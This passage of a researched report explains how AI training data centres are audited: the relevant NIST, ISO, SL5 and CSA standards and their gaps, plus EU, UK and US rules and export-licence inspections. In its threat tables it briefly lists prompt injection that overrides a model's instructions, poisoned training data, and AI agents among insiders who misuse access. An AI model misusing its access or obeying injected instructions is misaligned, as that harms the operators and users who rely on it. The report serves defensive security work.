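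Ross and Pillitteri's assessment procedure for government contractors accompanies another NIST standard, SP 800-171. The third revision of that standard, from May 2024, has 97 requirements. US defence contracts continued to use the second revision, which has 110, so an assessment report needs to name the revision. The contract determines whether the contractor, its customer or an outside firm does the assessment, and how long the result remains valid.

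NIST derived SP 800-171 from the moderate baseline by keeping the controls that protect confidentiality and dropping nearly all the contingency planning. An operator could therefore satisfy every requirement and still have no workable plan for restarting a training run after a cooling failure. Uptime Tiers have almost the opposite focus, because they rate a facility's ability to keep running.

### Reading a real certificate

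SGS, a large certification company, issued the three-page *Certificate TW07/00009* (2024) to Taiwan's National Center for High-performance Computing under ISO/IEC 27001:2022.

It covers the headquarters in Hsinchu and branches in Taichung and Tainan, so a machine that the centre ran anywhere else would fall outside it. The services include the supercomputing service, a public computing cloud, storage and backup, the research network TWAREN and a store of biomedical data. They differ slightly by site. Hsinchu manages accounts for the website through which users obtain computing time, Taichung only answers enquiries about that process, and the Tainan entry does not mention it. An auditor checking how the centre opens and closes accounts would therefore start in Hsinchu.

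The wording is broad, covering data centres, communication networks and "associated data processing facilities", which could well include the management network that the example site's short scope statement left out. But it does not mention accelerators, firmware or model weights, and it refers to version 13 of the Statement of Applicability instead of listing controls. A prospective customer should ask for that document, check which controls it excludes and why, and find out whether the centre has since replaced it.

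The centre has held a certificate since 2006, and this is the sixteenth issue. It was valid from 6 September 2024 to 29 May 2026, provided surveillance audits remained satisfactory. That is under 21 months, probably because SGS reissued it partway through a three-year cycle. The end date has now passed, so anyone relying on the centre's certification today needs a newer certificate.

### The gap analysis of February 2026

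The Foundation for American Innovation surveyed the most widely used security standards to see whether they suit AI training. It looked for cases where accelerators break the standards' assumptions about a site's architecture, where to enforce rules and what defenders can see. Besides SP 800-53, SP 800-171, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, it names NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 and AI Risk Management Framework, and the control matrices of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. It found six main gaps. The last column gives a question about each gap for the example site.

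| Gap | The difficulty | What an auditor could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and traffic | Dividing up the network and inspecting traffic in transit work less well inside a training cluster | What stops one server from reaching another workload's data? |
| Management systems | An intrusion here can spread across the cluster | Which machines can log in to a BMC? |
| Hardware, firmware and supply chain | Accelerators, network cards and switches all run firmware that the site has to trust, and few vendors sell them, so buyers have little leverage | Who checked each firmware version before installation? |
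| Checkpoints | Standards say too little about keeping them intact and restricting access | Who can read, replace or delete one? |
| Detection and response | Ordinary monitoring may not keep up with the traffic, and containing an intruder wastes computing time | Who may halt the training run, and on what evidence? |
| Physical security and emanations | Outside classified sites, standards rarely ask for enough protection against signals that leak from equipment | Could the assumed attacker exploit such signals? |

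Halting a run on all 10,000 accelerators for a day to look for an intruder costs $480,000 at the $2 per accelerator-hour assumed earlier. An operator that has not decided beforehand who can approve a halt will be tempted to keep the run going.

Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. SP 800-53 already has many access controls that an operator could apply to checkpoints once someone has declared them critical data. It also has a control against leaking signals, which even the high baseline omits, but an operator worried about state attackers can add it. Inspecting traffic between accelerators is harder because the Foundation finds that those networks lack the necessary inspection points, and rewriting a standard will not create them.

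Despite the six gaps, the Foundation regards many of the existing controls as "foundational". It advises starting from the high baseline and writing an overlay, a document that adapts a baseline to one kind of system. The overlay would record where accelerator networks need a compensating control, meaning a different safeguard in place of the standard one. Meanwhile, operators should treat checkpoint stores as highly privileged systems and management networks as "Tier-0", the most sensitive category (unrelated to Uptime's Tiers). They should also prepare response plans for stolen weights and poisoned checkpoints that allow for slow recovery and for intruders who stay hidden for a long time. This seems the sensible course for an operator that needs an audit soon, and NIST has begun work on overlays for supercomputers and AI systems.

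### Matching the standard to the question

| Standard | Question it answers | Examiner | Result and how long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 50600, ISO/IEC 22237 | Do the building's power, cooling and physical protection fit the owner's risk analysis? | Any certifier, using its own criteria | Certificate with classes; two or three years in the examples above |
| TIA-942 | Does the design or the built site meet its rating? | A company with a TIA licence | Certificate; one year for a design, three for a site |
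| Uptime Tiers | Can the site keep running through maintenance or a fault? | Uptime only | Certificate; two years for a design, until modification for a building |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Does the organisation manage the information risks that it has identified? | Certification body, preferably accredited | Certificate; normally three years, with surveillance audits |
| SOC 2 | Were the described controls well designed and, in Type 2, did they work? | Licensed accounting firm | Report with an opinion; no expiry date |
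| SP 800-53 | Does the system have the controls that its impact level calls for? | Agency, outside assessor or the operator itself | Findings for each control; no fixed term |
| SP 800-171 | Does a contractor keep sensitive government information confidential? | Contractor, customer or outside assessor | Findings for each requirement; the contract sets the term |

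## Standards written for supercomputers and AI data centres

Three documents from 2026 partly fill the gaps that the general standards leave around accelerators, checkpoints and management networks. NIST has finished an overlay for supercomputers and drafted a threat analysis for AI data centres. The SL5 Task Force has drafted an overlay for sites that expect attacks from the most capable states.

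### NIST's overlay for supercomputers

The draft of NIST's SP 800-234, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), starts from the 287 controls of the moderate baseline, adds a control that limits how many sessions a user may have open at once, and tailors 60 of the resulting 288. The final version, which NIST released in May 2026 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), keeps the same baseline and the same number of tailored controls. Individual passages may have changed since the draft, so an auditor should work from the final text.

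People from NIST, US national laboratories, NASA, the Defense Department and universities wrote the draft, and their changes address problems familiar to administrators of large machines. Some changes apply to the whole machine and others to only one of the four zones. The other 228 controls in the draft are unchanged, including all those on incident response, staff screening and the supply chain.

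Encryption is the clearest example of a requirement that has to change for performance reasons. The baseline requires operators to encrypt data in transit. In a supercomputer, thousands of processors exchange partial results and wait for each other, so a small delay on each message holds up the whole job. Guo and colleagues accept that encrypting this internal traffic may not be practical yet. As a compensating control, they suggest a private network that outside machines cannot reach. The auditor then checks whether anyone unauthorised can get onto that network, rather than whether its traffic is encrypted. Operators must still encrypt connections to the outside.

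Automatic logout is safe on an office system but can hang a job on a supercomputer, where a user may look idle only because one server is waiting for another to finish. Guo and colleagues therefore advise against logging out anyone with a job running on the compute nodes. On the login nodes, they recommend tools such as tmux, which keep a program running after its user disconnects, so that the operator can enforce a time limit. They report that many sites never ask users to log in again during a session, and suggest locking the screen of the user's own computer to reduce the risk. These allowances do not extend to administrators in the management zone.

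Regular malware scans can also overload shared storage. If each of the example site's 1,250 servers scanned the same one-petabyte store, they would read 1,250 petabytes in total. The draft recommends scanning programs as they run, and relies on users' own computers to scan files before they arrive. It also allows operators to scan just one of a group of identical servers for known vulnerabilities. This works for finding a missing patch, but it would miss an intruder who had altered the firmware on five other servers in the group.

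A job that starts on a thousand servers can produce the same log entry a thousand times. Guo and colleagues say operators can remove duplicates and, where the risk is tolerable, record fewer types of events. They give the management zone the highest priority for detailed logging, then the access zone, and put storage and computing last.

Some of the tailoring adds requirements instead of relaxing them. For example, operators must clear a user's data from an accelerator before assigning the accelerator to someone else. The draft also notes that assessors who know supercomputers produce more effective assessments.

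### Where an AI site differs from the overlay's assumptions

The overlay covers AI training among other uses, but several of its concessions make sense mainly for scientific work. The draft treats full backups as often impractical, partly because intermediate results change frequently and have "little innate value". A training checkpoint is also an intermediate result, but it may be worth almost as much as the finished model. Its owner needs to keep a few protected backups and know where every copy is.

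The overlay's logging order is also wrong for an AI site. It puts storage near the bottom, but a thief who wants a checkpoint will probably read it from there. An operator can discard routine entries from the compute nodes, but it should record every read of a checkpoint or a finished model.

The overlay limits its integrity control to system software, firmware and system information, excluding whatever users manage themselves. At the example site, that would exclude the tenant's weights. Guo and colleagues have a good reason for this, since regularly checking an entire parallel file system is often infeasible. The tenant can instead check only its checkpoints, by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of each one when saving it and comparing fingerprints before loading it.

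Emergency power is optional for the compute nodes, on the grounds that an interrupted job can restart and still give the correct answer. This is true of the training run, but users of the public service would have no answers until power returned.

Patching is harder to settle because a long job may outlast the operator's deadline for installing patches, and the draft says only that such cases need special handling. Waiting for the job to finish has become more dangerous, because attackers now exploit newly disclosed flaws much sooner than they did in 2018. The example operator could save a checkpoint, install an urgent patch and restart the job. Pausing all 10,000 accelerators would cost $20,000 an hour at the price assumed earlier, which is cheap compared with losing a model.

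Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with several tenants, like the one at the example site, may need its own overlay.

### NIST's draft for AI data centres

NIST's SP 800-239, a July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson, examines how security differs for machines built for AI. It groups the threats and difficulties under 14 headings.

| Heading | Examples |
|---|---|
| Scale | Frequent failures and high speeds make unusual events hard to spot |
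| Data quality and origin | Someone steals or poisons data, or nobody can show where it came from |
| Regulation and audit | An operator cannot prove that a model has not memorised personal data |
| Virtual environments | A tenant's program escapes its container and reaches the host machine |
| Denial of service | Attackers cut off the live data that a training job needs |
| Prompts | Users override a model's instructions, or copy its abilities by questioning it |
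| Supply chain | Hardware arrives with a back door, or a public repository offers a malicious model |
| Several tenants | Data leak between customers, or one customer's job starves another's |
| Insiders | Staff, contractors or AI agents misuse their access |
| Silent data corruption | A defective chip gives wrong results without reporting an error |
| New and AI-powered attacks | Attackers exploit new flaws faster and at lower cost |
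| Training across several sites | Someone intercepts traffic on the links between them |
| Firmware | Malicious code survives when staff reinstall the operating system |
| Accelerators | Memory still holds the last tenant's data, or an attack on it makes a model less accurate |

Several of these threats involve no break-in at the data centre. In December 2022, attackers compromised PyTorch, a widely used software framework for training models, through a malicious component called torchtriton that PyTorch depended on. A site with good locks and firewalls could have installed the malicious component through its normal update process.

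Silent data corruption may involve no attacker. Manufacturers' tests miss some defective chips, and the arithmetic errors these chips make can skew a model. A saboteur might want the same effect, so an auditor should ask how the operator would distinguish sabotage from faulty hardware. Guo and Tomlinson describe Google's defences as a combination of software checks, hardware screening and redundancy.

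The draft's six recommendations are broad:

- Strengthen the access zone, starting with a log of users' queries and the model's responses.
- Monitor access to data and models, and keep the records needed for an audit.
- Verify every request, even one from inside the network (the "zero trust" approach), and use hardware that can prove which software it started with.
- Require a person's approval for critical actions, such as releasing a model to the public.
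- Make long jobs able to survive faults, for example by recomputing only the lost part of a training step instead of returning to a checkpoint.
- Design security and its verification into the site from the beginning.

An auditor cannot grade a site against any of these until the operator turns them into specific rules. For model releases, the rule could be that nobody can put new weights into the public service without a second person's approval, and that the log must show both names. An auditor could then check the log for both names on ten releases, and try to release a test model without approval.

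Guo and Tomlinson criticise point-in-time audits and propose a more demanding approach, in which operators would track data from its arrival to its influence on the weights and produce detailed reports without slowing the computation. Tracking that influence is ambitious, because tracing one document's effect on a trillion weights is still a research problem. The proposal is also in tension with SP 800-234, which lets operators reduce logging to protect performance. NIST has not yet explained how an AI site should balance detailed logging against performance.

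Two of the subjects that the draft leaves to companion work, supply-chain attacks and insiders, are among the threats it lists, but neither has its own recommendation. Guo and Tomlinson accepted comments until 25 September 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version or the companion work since then. A supplier that advertises "compliance with SP 800-239" is therefore claiming to comply with a draft that contains no numbered requirements.

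### The SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 standard as an overlay on SP 800-53. Version 0.1 is from March 2026, and an online copy is marked as updated on 4 June. The standard has 43 controls in 10 families, including 11 for communications protection, nine for the supply chain, and one each for software configuration and device identification. Ten of the 43 controls mainly refer to NIST's separate guide on supply-chain risk.

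The list is short because this version covers only work that organisations must start years ahead, such as constructing buildings, influencing chip designs and recruiting trustworthy staff. A site that met all 43 would still need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. Later versions will map the standard to Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department baseline.

The design centres on a network with no connection to the outside world. It can link several sites through encrypted lines. The network contains "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks for the systems that need direct access to a protected model to train it, run it or study its internal workings. Staff may run only tested and cryptographically signed code in an enclave, and cannot program there interactively. They do experimental work in the wider isolated network, where AI models can also write and run experiments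 in confined environments.

Each enclave must fit inside one facility, with a physical cap on outgoing bandwidth. Staff have to carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted storage devices. This would make training one model across several sites very awkward, since the accelerators need to combine their updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest synchronising once a day by physical delivery, but call the idea speculative.

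Accelerators must keep data secret from the server they sit in, encrypt what they send each other, refuse unsigned code and resist physical tampering. Current products do not meet all of these requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on protections in the server's main processor. Commercial security designs also exclude physical attacks. Current products have no mechanism to prevent an attacker from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks data.

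Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Those at the highest level undergo interviews and repeat screening every 13 months, and only they may enter the protected rooms without an escort. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. Data from outside stays in a separate staging area until software has screened it for poisoning and other attacks, and people review suspicious items.

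SP 800-234 and the SL5 standard both adapt the same catalogue, so they sometimes give opposite instructions about the same control.

| SP 800-53 control | Supercomputer overlay (2025 draft) | SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|
| AC-4, controlling data flows | Operators may inspect a copy of the traffic while the original continues | Outside data waits until it passes screening |
| CM-7(5), approved software only | Users may run their own programs, because a list would need constant updates | Nothing runs in an enclave without testing and a signature |
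| SC-8(1), encryption in transit | Operators may leave internal traffic unencrypted | Accelerators in an enclave encrypt everything they exchange |
| SI-3, malicious code | Operators may cut back scans that harm performance | Poisoned data and jailbreak attempts count as malicious code |

An auditor who is told that a site "follows a NIST overlay" therefore needs to ask which one. A university whose researchers write their own programs could hardly function under the rules in the right-hand column, and it would be reckless for a company protecting a frontier model to adopt those in the middle column unchanged.

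### Can anyone build an SL5 site?

Thiergart and colleagues leave three main questions open, namely whether private employers can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious training data, and whether long-distance links can withstand a state attacker even with several encryption devices in series. They also ask whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, how far companies may monitor employees in states such as California and Illinois, and how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard.

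Under version 0.1, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility, whereas a government would accredit a classified facility. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. It gives an outside customer little, since the person who signs works for the company that benefits.

The standard includes no cost estimate. If the example operator needed people in the hall around the clock, filling two posts under the staffing rule would take about ten employees, a quarter of its workforce, all vetted to the highest level. The operator would also need different accelerators and a rebuilt hall, and would have to move the public service elsewhere because an SL5 network has no publicly accessible systems.

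Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Chip designers must add security features before a design goes to the factory, so a company cannot order these features at short notice. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice does not reach SL5, and that on present trends AI will probably start automating AI research before any site does. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and facilities, which suggests that people close to the problem doubt whether companies will reach SL5 alone.

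The standard has credible contributors. The people thanked in it include security chiefs from leading AI companies and a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. RAND's more optimistic view of high-security sites applies only to those that run finished models. Training is harder to isolate because it needs large amounts of outside data, frequent code changes and, increasingly, several sites. Version 0.1 is therefore most useful to a company near the frontier as a list of things to start now. For most other operators, it is more useful as a source of individual ideas, some of them cheap, such as requiring two people to approve any operation on the weights.

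### Other lists for AI systems

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix covers organisations that build, host or use AI. Its first version, from July 2025, had 243 control objectives in 18 domains; the current version is 1.1. The Alliance also publishes guidelines for auditing the controls. The matrix distinguishes between cloud, model and application providers, which would help the three parties at the example site decide who runs each safeguard. But it is a broad catalogue, and an auditor would need other criteria for the fast network or the cooling plant. Providers can publish self-assessments in the Alliance's STAR for AI registry, where a higher level also requires certification to the international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001.

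NIST's COSAiS project (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) is adapting SP 800-53 to particular uses of AI. Its August 2025 plan proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents and AI developers. These overlays concern AI software and the people who build or use it more than the facility that houses it. Because they draw on the same catalogue of controls as SP 800-234, an operator should eventually be able to use both, for instance by applying the supercomputer overlay to the compute nodes and the generative AI overlay to the public-facing service.

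OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common weaknesses in web applications, published a list of AI data-centre risks in 2026. OWASP's risk lists are meant to raise awareness, so an auditor can use this one to check for overlooked threats but cannot certify a site against it.

### Which of them are binding

None of these documents binds a private operator by itself, although a contract or a regulator could require one.

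| Document | Status | Formal result available |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-234 | Final; voluntary outside the US government | Assessment findings, but no NIST certificate |
| SP 800-239 | Draft analysis | None |
| SL5 standard 0.1 | Preliminary draft; voluntary | Accreditation by the company's own security chief |
| AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | Published; voluntary | Registry entry, with ISO/IEC 42001 certification at a higher level |
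| COSAiS overlays | In development; voluntary | None |
| OWASP list | Published; voluntary | None |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the only certificate in the table, and like ISO/IEC 27001, it would not show that anyone had examined the accelerators.

### Combining them at the example site

A workable rule is to start from NIST's high baseline and relax a control only if the operator has measured how much it slows the system and an auditor can test its replacement. The operator then checks the resulting set of controls against the 14 threats in SP 800-239 and adds any SL5 controls it can afford. SP 800-234 gives almost no guidance on the controls that the high baseline adds to the moderate one, so the operator must judge for itself how they affect performance.

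| Subject | Decision | What the auditor tests |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic between training accelerators | Leave unencrypted on a private network, as SP 800-234 allows | Whether the public service or an office computer can reach that network |
| Copying finished weights to inference servers | Encrypt | A captured sample of the traffic |
| Logging | Drop duplicate entries from compute nodes, but record every read of weights or checkpoints | Whether a test read appears in the log |
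| Idle users | Let training jobs continue; log administrators out | An abandoned administrator session |
| Emergency power | Optional for training; enough for the public service to meet its four-hour target | A planned switch to backup power |
| Urgent patches | Save a checkpoint and pause the run | Dates of recent patches, and who may order a pause |
| Bulk copies of weights | Two people must approve, as in the SL5 standard | An attempt by one administrator acting alone |
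| New accelerators | Test a sample on delivery, as in the SL5 standard | Test records, and whether a chip rejects unsigned firmware |

The first two rows differ because encryption adds much more overhead to training than to copying a model. Training accelerators exchange data throughout a run that lasts weeks. A two-terabyte model takes less than three minutes to copy over a link of 100 gigabits per second, and the operator copies it only when releasing a model or adding servers. Even if encryption doubled the copying time, the operator would have no good reason to leave it out.

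The comparison with SP 800-239 adds a routine test for chips that give wrong answers and checks on prompts that try to override the public model's instructions, both of which the operator might otherwise have missed. The NIST draft excludes the landlord's cooling plant, so the auditor needs to assess it separately and can use the physical and maintenance controls in the high baseline, together with whichever building standard the landlord claims to meet.

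The audit report should then include its criteria, which are the SP 800-53 (with release number) high baseline as tailored using SP 800-234, and the list of exceptions. A customer could see from that list that the training traffic is unencrypted and decide whether a private network is enough protection.

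## Laws, contracts and export licences that require an audit

A law, a customer's contract or an export licence can require a site to have an audit, depending on where the site is, who its customers are and where its chips came from. The table shows the requirements as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Who can demand an audit or inspection |
|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 directive | In force through national laws | National cyber security authorities |
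| EU AI Act, security duty for the largest models | In force | European Commission, which can demand documents and evaluate the model |
| UK rules for cloud providers | In force | Information Commissioner |
| UK rules for data centres | Bill still in Parliament | Ofcom, once the rules start |
| US FedRAMP | In force for cloud services sold to federal agencies | The programme and the agencies that buy the service |
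| US Data Security Program | In force | The rule itself requires a yearly audit for certain deals |
| US licences for advanced chips | In force, with major changes in November 2026 | US Commerce Department, through licence conditions |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | Withdrawal announced in May 2025 | Nobody |

### The European Union

The EU's 2022 NIS2 directive lists data-centre and cloud providers under its sectors of high criticality, but leaves out data centres that an organisation runs only for its own purposes. At the example site, the landlord provides a data-centre service and the operator probably provides a cloud service, so an authority could examine both.

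EU rules treat a company as large, whatever its headcount, if its turnover exceeds €50 million and its assets exceed €43 million. The example operator employs 40 people, but renting out all 10,000 accelerators for a year at $2 an hour each would bring in about $175 million. At an assumed $30,000 each, the accelerators would also add $300 million to its assets. The operator would therefore count as large, which would make it an "essential entity", the more closely supervised class.

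Authorities can inspect an essential entity on site, make random checks, scan its systems and order regular or targeted security audits. They can also demand the results of earlier audits and the evidence behind them. If an independent body carries out a targeted audit, the audited company normally pays. Medium-sized providers are usually "important entities", which the authority examines only after seeing signs of a breach.

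A 2024 regulation implementing the EU's NIS2 directive requires data-centre and cloud providers to arrange independent reviews of their security at planned intervals. NIS2 itself does not require every operator to hire an outside auditor each year. Employees may do the review if they are outside the chain of command of the area under review, which is hard to arrange in a team of 40. The same regulation makes compromised physical access to a data centre a reportable incident. The provider must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

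Contracts with customers can add further audit rights. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank that depends on an outside computing service for a critical function must have a contract that lets the bank and its supervisors inspect and audit the provider. The example operator would have to accept those terms to sign up such a bank.

The AI Act puts its security duty on the company that provides a model, not on the data centre. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The example site's 10,000 accelerators would reach that total in about 29 days if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A tenant whose models are well behind the most advanced ones could therefore still fall under the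 duty.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, roughly the attackers in RAND's SL3. Companies may replace the code's listed safeguards with others that achieve the same objectives. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

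The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but the Act does not require routine inspections of data centres. The model's provider therefore needs a contract that lets it collect evidence from the data centre's operator.

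### The United Kingdom

Britain has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since September 2024, according to *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the House of Commons Library. That status brought no minimum security requirements. The UK government's policy paper *Data centres* proposes to add them through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and to have the communications regulator Ofcom handle day-to-day supervision.

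The Bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider it again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after it passes, ministers must make further regulations before the data-centre duties start. Singapore, by contrast, passed a law in October that will require licences for about two-thirds of its data centres, as Lee (2026) reported in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*.

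The *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), as introduced, sets thresholds by the maximum electrical power available to the computing equipment. The rules apply at 1 megawatt to a site that serves outside customers, and at 10 megawatts to one that a company runs solely for itself. If an accelerator and its share of the server draw 1.3 kilowatts, those thresholds correspond to about 770 and 7,700 accelerators. The example site would draw 13 megawatts, above both thresholds. The Bill would regulate the landlord, because it defines a data-centre service as providing the building together with its power, cooling and security. The operator may count as a cloud provider, in which case a second regulator would oversee the same hall.

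Ofcom would use an inspection power that already exists for other essential services. Under *Power of inspection*, regulation 16 of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, a regulator can inspect a company, appoint someone else to do so, or direct the company to appoint an approved inspector. The company may have to pay for the inspection. Inspectors can enter the premises, question staff, run tests, copy documents, and remove documents or equipment. They must keep whatever they take secure, which matters because a removed server might contain a tenant's model weights. They must also take steps to ensure that an inspection does not stop the company from meeting its duties under the regulations.

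The Bill also provides for a code of practice, which regulators and courts would have to take into account, although departing from it would not in itself be evidence of a breach. Once ministers issue the code, an auditor preparing a British site for inspection should use it as a main criterion. Operators would have to report incidents on the same 24-hour and 72-hour timetable as in the EU. The government also wants reports of near misses, so an auditor should ask for records of attacks that failed.

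*UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes the government's August amendments to the Bill, which would let ministers order a data centre to stop buying from a vendor or remove equipment already installed. Ministers could also forbid the company to discuss the order. An operator that cannot list its equipment by manufacturer would struggle to comply with such an order.

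A further amendment, from October, concerns AI companies. Smith (2026) argued in the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect these companies and make them test their models. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives a milder account, in which the government wants to learn how AI security incidents happen and would consult industry before writing detailed rules. AI developers can't know what an inspection would involve until those rules exist.

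### The United States

The United States has no general security baseline for private data centres. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) notes that no federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres, and proposes making these sites a separate critical infrastructure sector. For now, operators most often face a compulsory audit because they sell to the government.

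Agencies make NIST's voluntary guidance binding by writing it into their contracts. Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) gives SP 800-53 as the main example, since federal acquisition rules and FedRAMP require contractors to implement it. The law firm thinks SP 800-239 could become binding in the same way once NIST finishes it.

FedRAMP is the federal programme for approving cloud services. On its established route, an accredited outside assessor tests the service before an agency approves it, and again every year after that. A newer route, FedRAMP 20x, relies more on automated evidence. Both routes approve a defined service, so the example operator could get its public inference service approved without the approval covering the training cluster in the same hall. Under a separate scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, many defence contractors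 need an outside assessment against SP 800-171 every three years.

Other federal rules apply even to sites with no government customers. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) names foreign investment, data and export controls as the main ones:

- The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review foreign stakes in a data centre, including some minority stakes, and land deals near listed military sites. When it approves a deal on conditions, these often include audits by a third party.
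- The Justice Department's Data Security Program restricts deals that could give countries such as China, or people linked to them, access to bulk personal data about Americans or to certain government-related data. A company may make some of these deals if it meets security requirements, and it must then have an independent audit for each calendar year in which it does so.
- The Federal Communications Commission keeps a "Covered List" of communications equipment that it considers a security risk, and does not authorise new models of listed equipment for sale.

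The data rule can apply to a site because of an ordinary supplier. Suppose a tenant stores Americans' health records at the example site, and the operator hires a maintenance firm with a Chinese parent company. If the firm's remote connection reaches the storage servers, the operator may have made a restricted deal without noticing. An auditor should therefore check who owns each supplier that has a remote connection.

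### Conditions on exported chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced AI chips. Its licence conditions can subject sites in other countries to US inspection.

The fullest published description of security conditions on chip exports comes from a programme that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened to foreign data centres in 2024. An approved site, or "validated end-user", can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS could require new physical and logical security, deny certain people access and send US officials to inspect the site. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* adds that four US departments must approve each applicant and that the host government may have to give assurances. These assurances are useful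 because US officials have no general right to enter a building in another country.

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule revised the validated end-user programme as part of a worldwide licensing system. Its baseline security obligations for validated end-users were to take effect in January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells. But BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). An audit brief that cites those obligations therefore relies on a withdrawn rule, and an operator that wants validated status should ask BIS which terms now apply.

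In January 2026, BIS moved from presumed refusal to case-by-case review of applications to export certain chips to China and Macau. The rule covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The first figure is roughly the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its figure is about 15,800, which is under the limit. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists testing by a third party in the United States among the conditions. That test checks the chip's performance before export and does not assess the security of the data centre that receives it. The conditions on customer checks and remote access are closer to what a site auditor would examine.

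The latest change covers renting chips as well as buying them. BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Qualifying US-owned recipients are excepted, but their suppliers must report the transactions.

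If the example site were in Malaysia and had a Malaysian owner, it would need a licence for its next delivery of accelerators. If its training tenant also had a Chinese parent, the operator would have to find out whether the tenant's share counted as "significant". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that BIS guidance from May 2026 told genuine data-centre operators they need not stop using installed chips. That reassurance lasts only "until further notice" and was about the May guidance, so it may not cover the November rule.

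### An agreement with a host country

The United Arab Emirates provides the best-known example of government assurances. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 in April 2024, the companies assured the US and Emirati governments, through a binding agreement, that the technology would be used securely and responsibly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met strict security and reporting requirements.

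The public announcements show that conditions exist, but they do not specify who inspects the sites, how often, or what inspectors may see, so an outsider cannot judge from them whether the checks are any good. A prospective tenant should ask the operator for the audit clauses of its licence and the date of the last inspection.

### Protecting the owner and reassuring a foreign government

An ordinary security audit shows the owner whether someone could steal a model or stop the work. An export inspection may examine the same servers, but its purpose is to show the licensing government whether chips, or computing time on them, have reached someone it has barred.

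| Subject | Evidence for the owner | Evidence for the licensing government |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Firmware is genuine and unaltered | Every serial number delivered is on site, or has a repair or disposal record |
| Tenants | They cannot reach each other's data | Their ownership, traced to the ultimate parent |
| Computing time | No job runs without authorisation | Named customers account for all the hours used |
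| Staff and contractors | Each has only the access the job needs | None works for a barred organisation |
| Weights and checkpoints | Access lists, logs and attempts to copy them | Usually unnecessary, unless the licence covers them |

Counting chips works well against physical smuggling. If 50 of the example site's 10,000 accelerators were missing, an inspector who looked for 600 randomly chosen serial numbers would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Remote access leaves every chip in place, so the inspector has to compare the usage records with the hours available. The site has 7.2 million accelerator-hours available in a 30-day month. If the bills accounted for 6.6 million and the maintenance and idle logs for 300,000, the remaining 300,000 hours would equal about 417 accelerators running all month for an unknown user.

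A site can pass one of these audits and fail the other. An operator could protect its model weights very well but rent half its capacity to a barred company through a subsidiary, or it could account for every chip and customer but protect its weights poorly.

The two purposes can also conflict, because a foreign inspector with an administrator's account is one more person who could steal the weights. Inspectors do not need such an account to check serial numbers, contracts and hours. If the parties at the site already share an independent auditor, that auditor could also match the logs to the bills and give the government only the totals, the customers' identities and any unexplained hours. The operator should settle this arrangement before accepting the licence, because it will have little room to negotiate once the chips are installed.

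## Planning the audit, gathering evidence and grading findings

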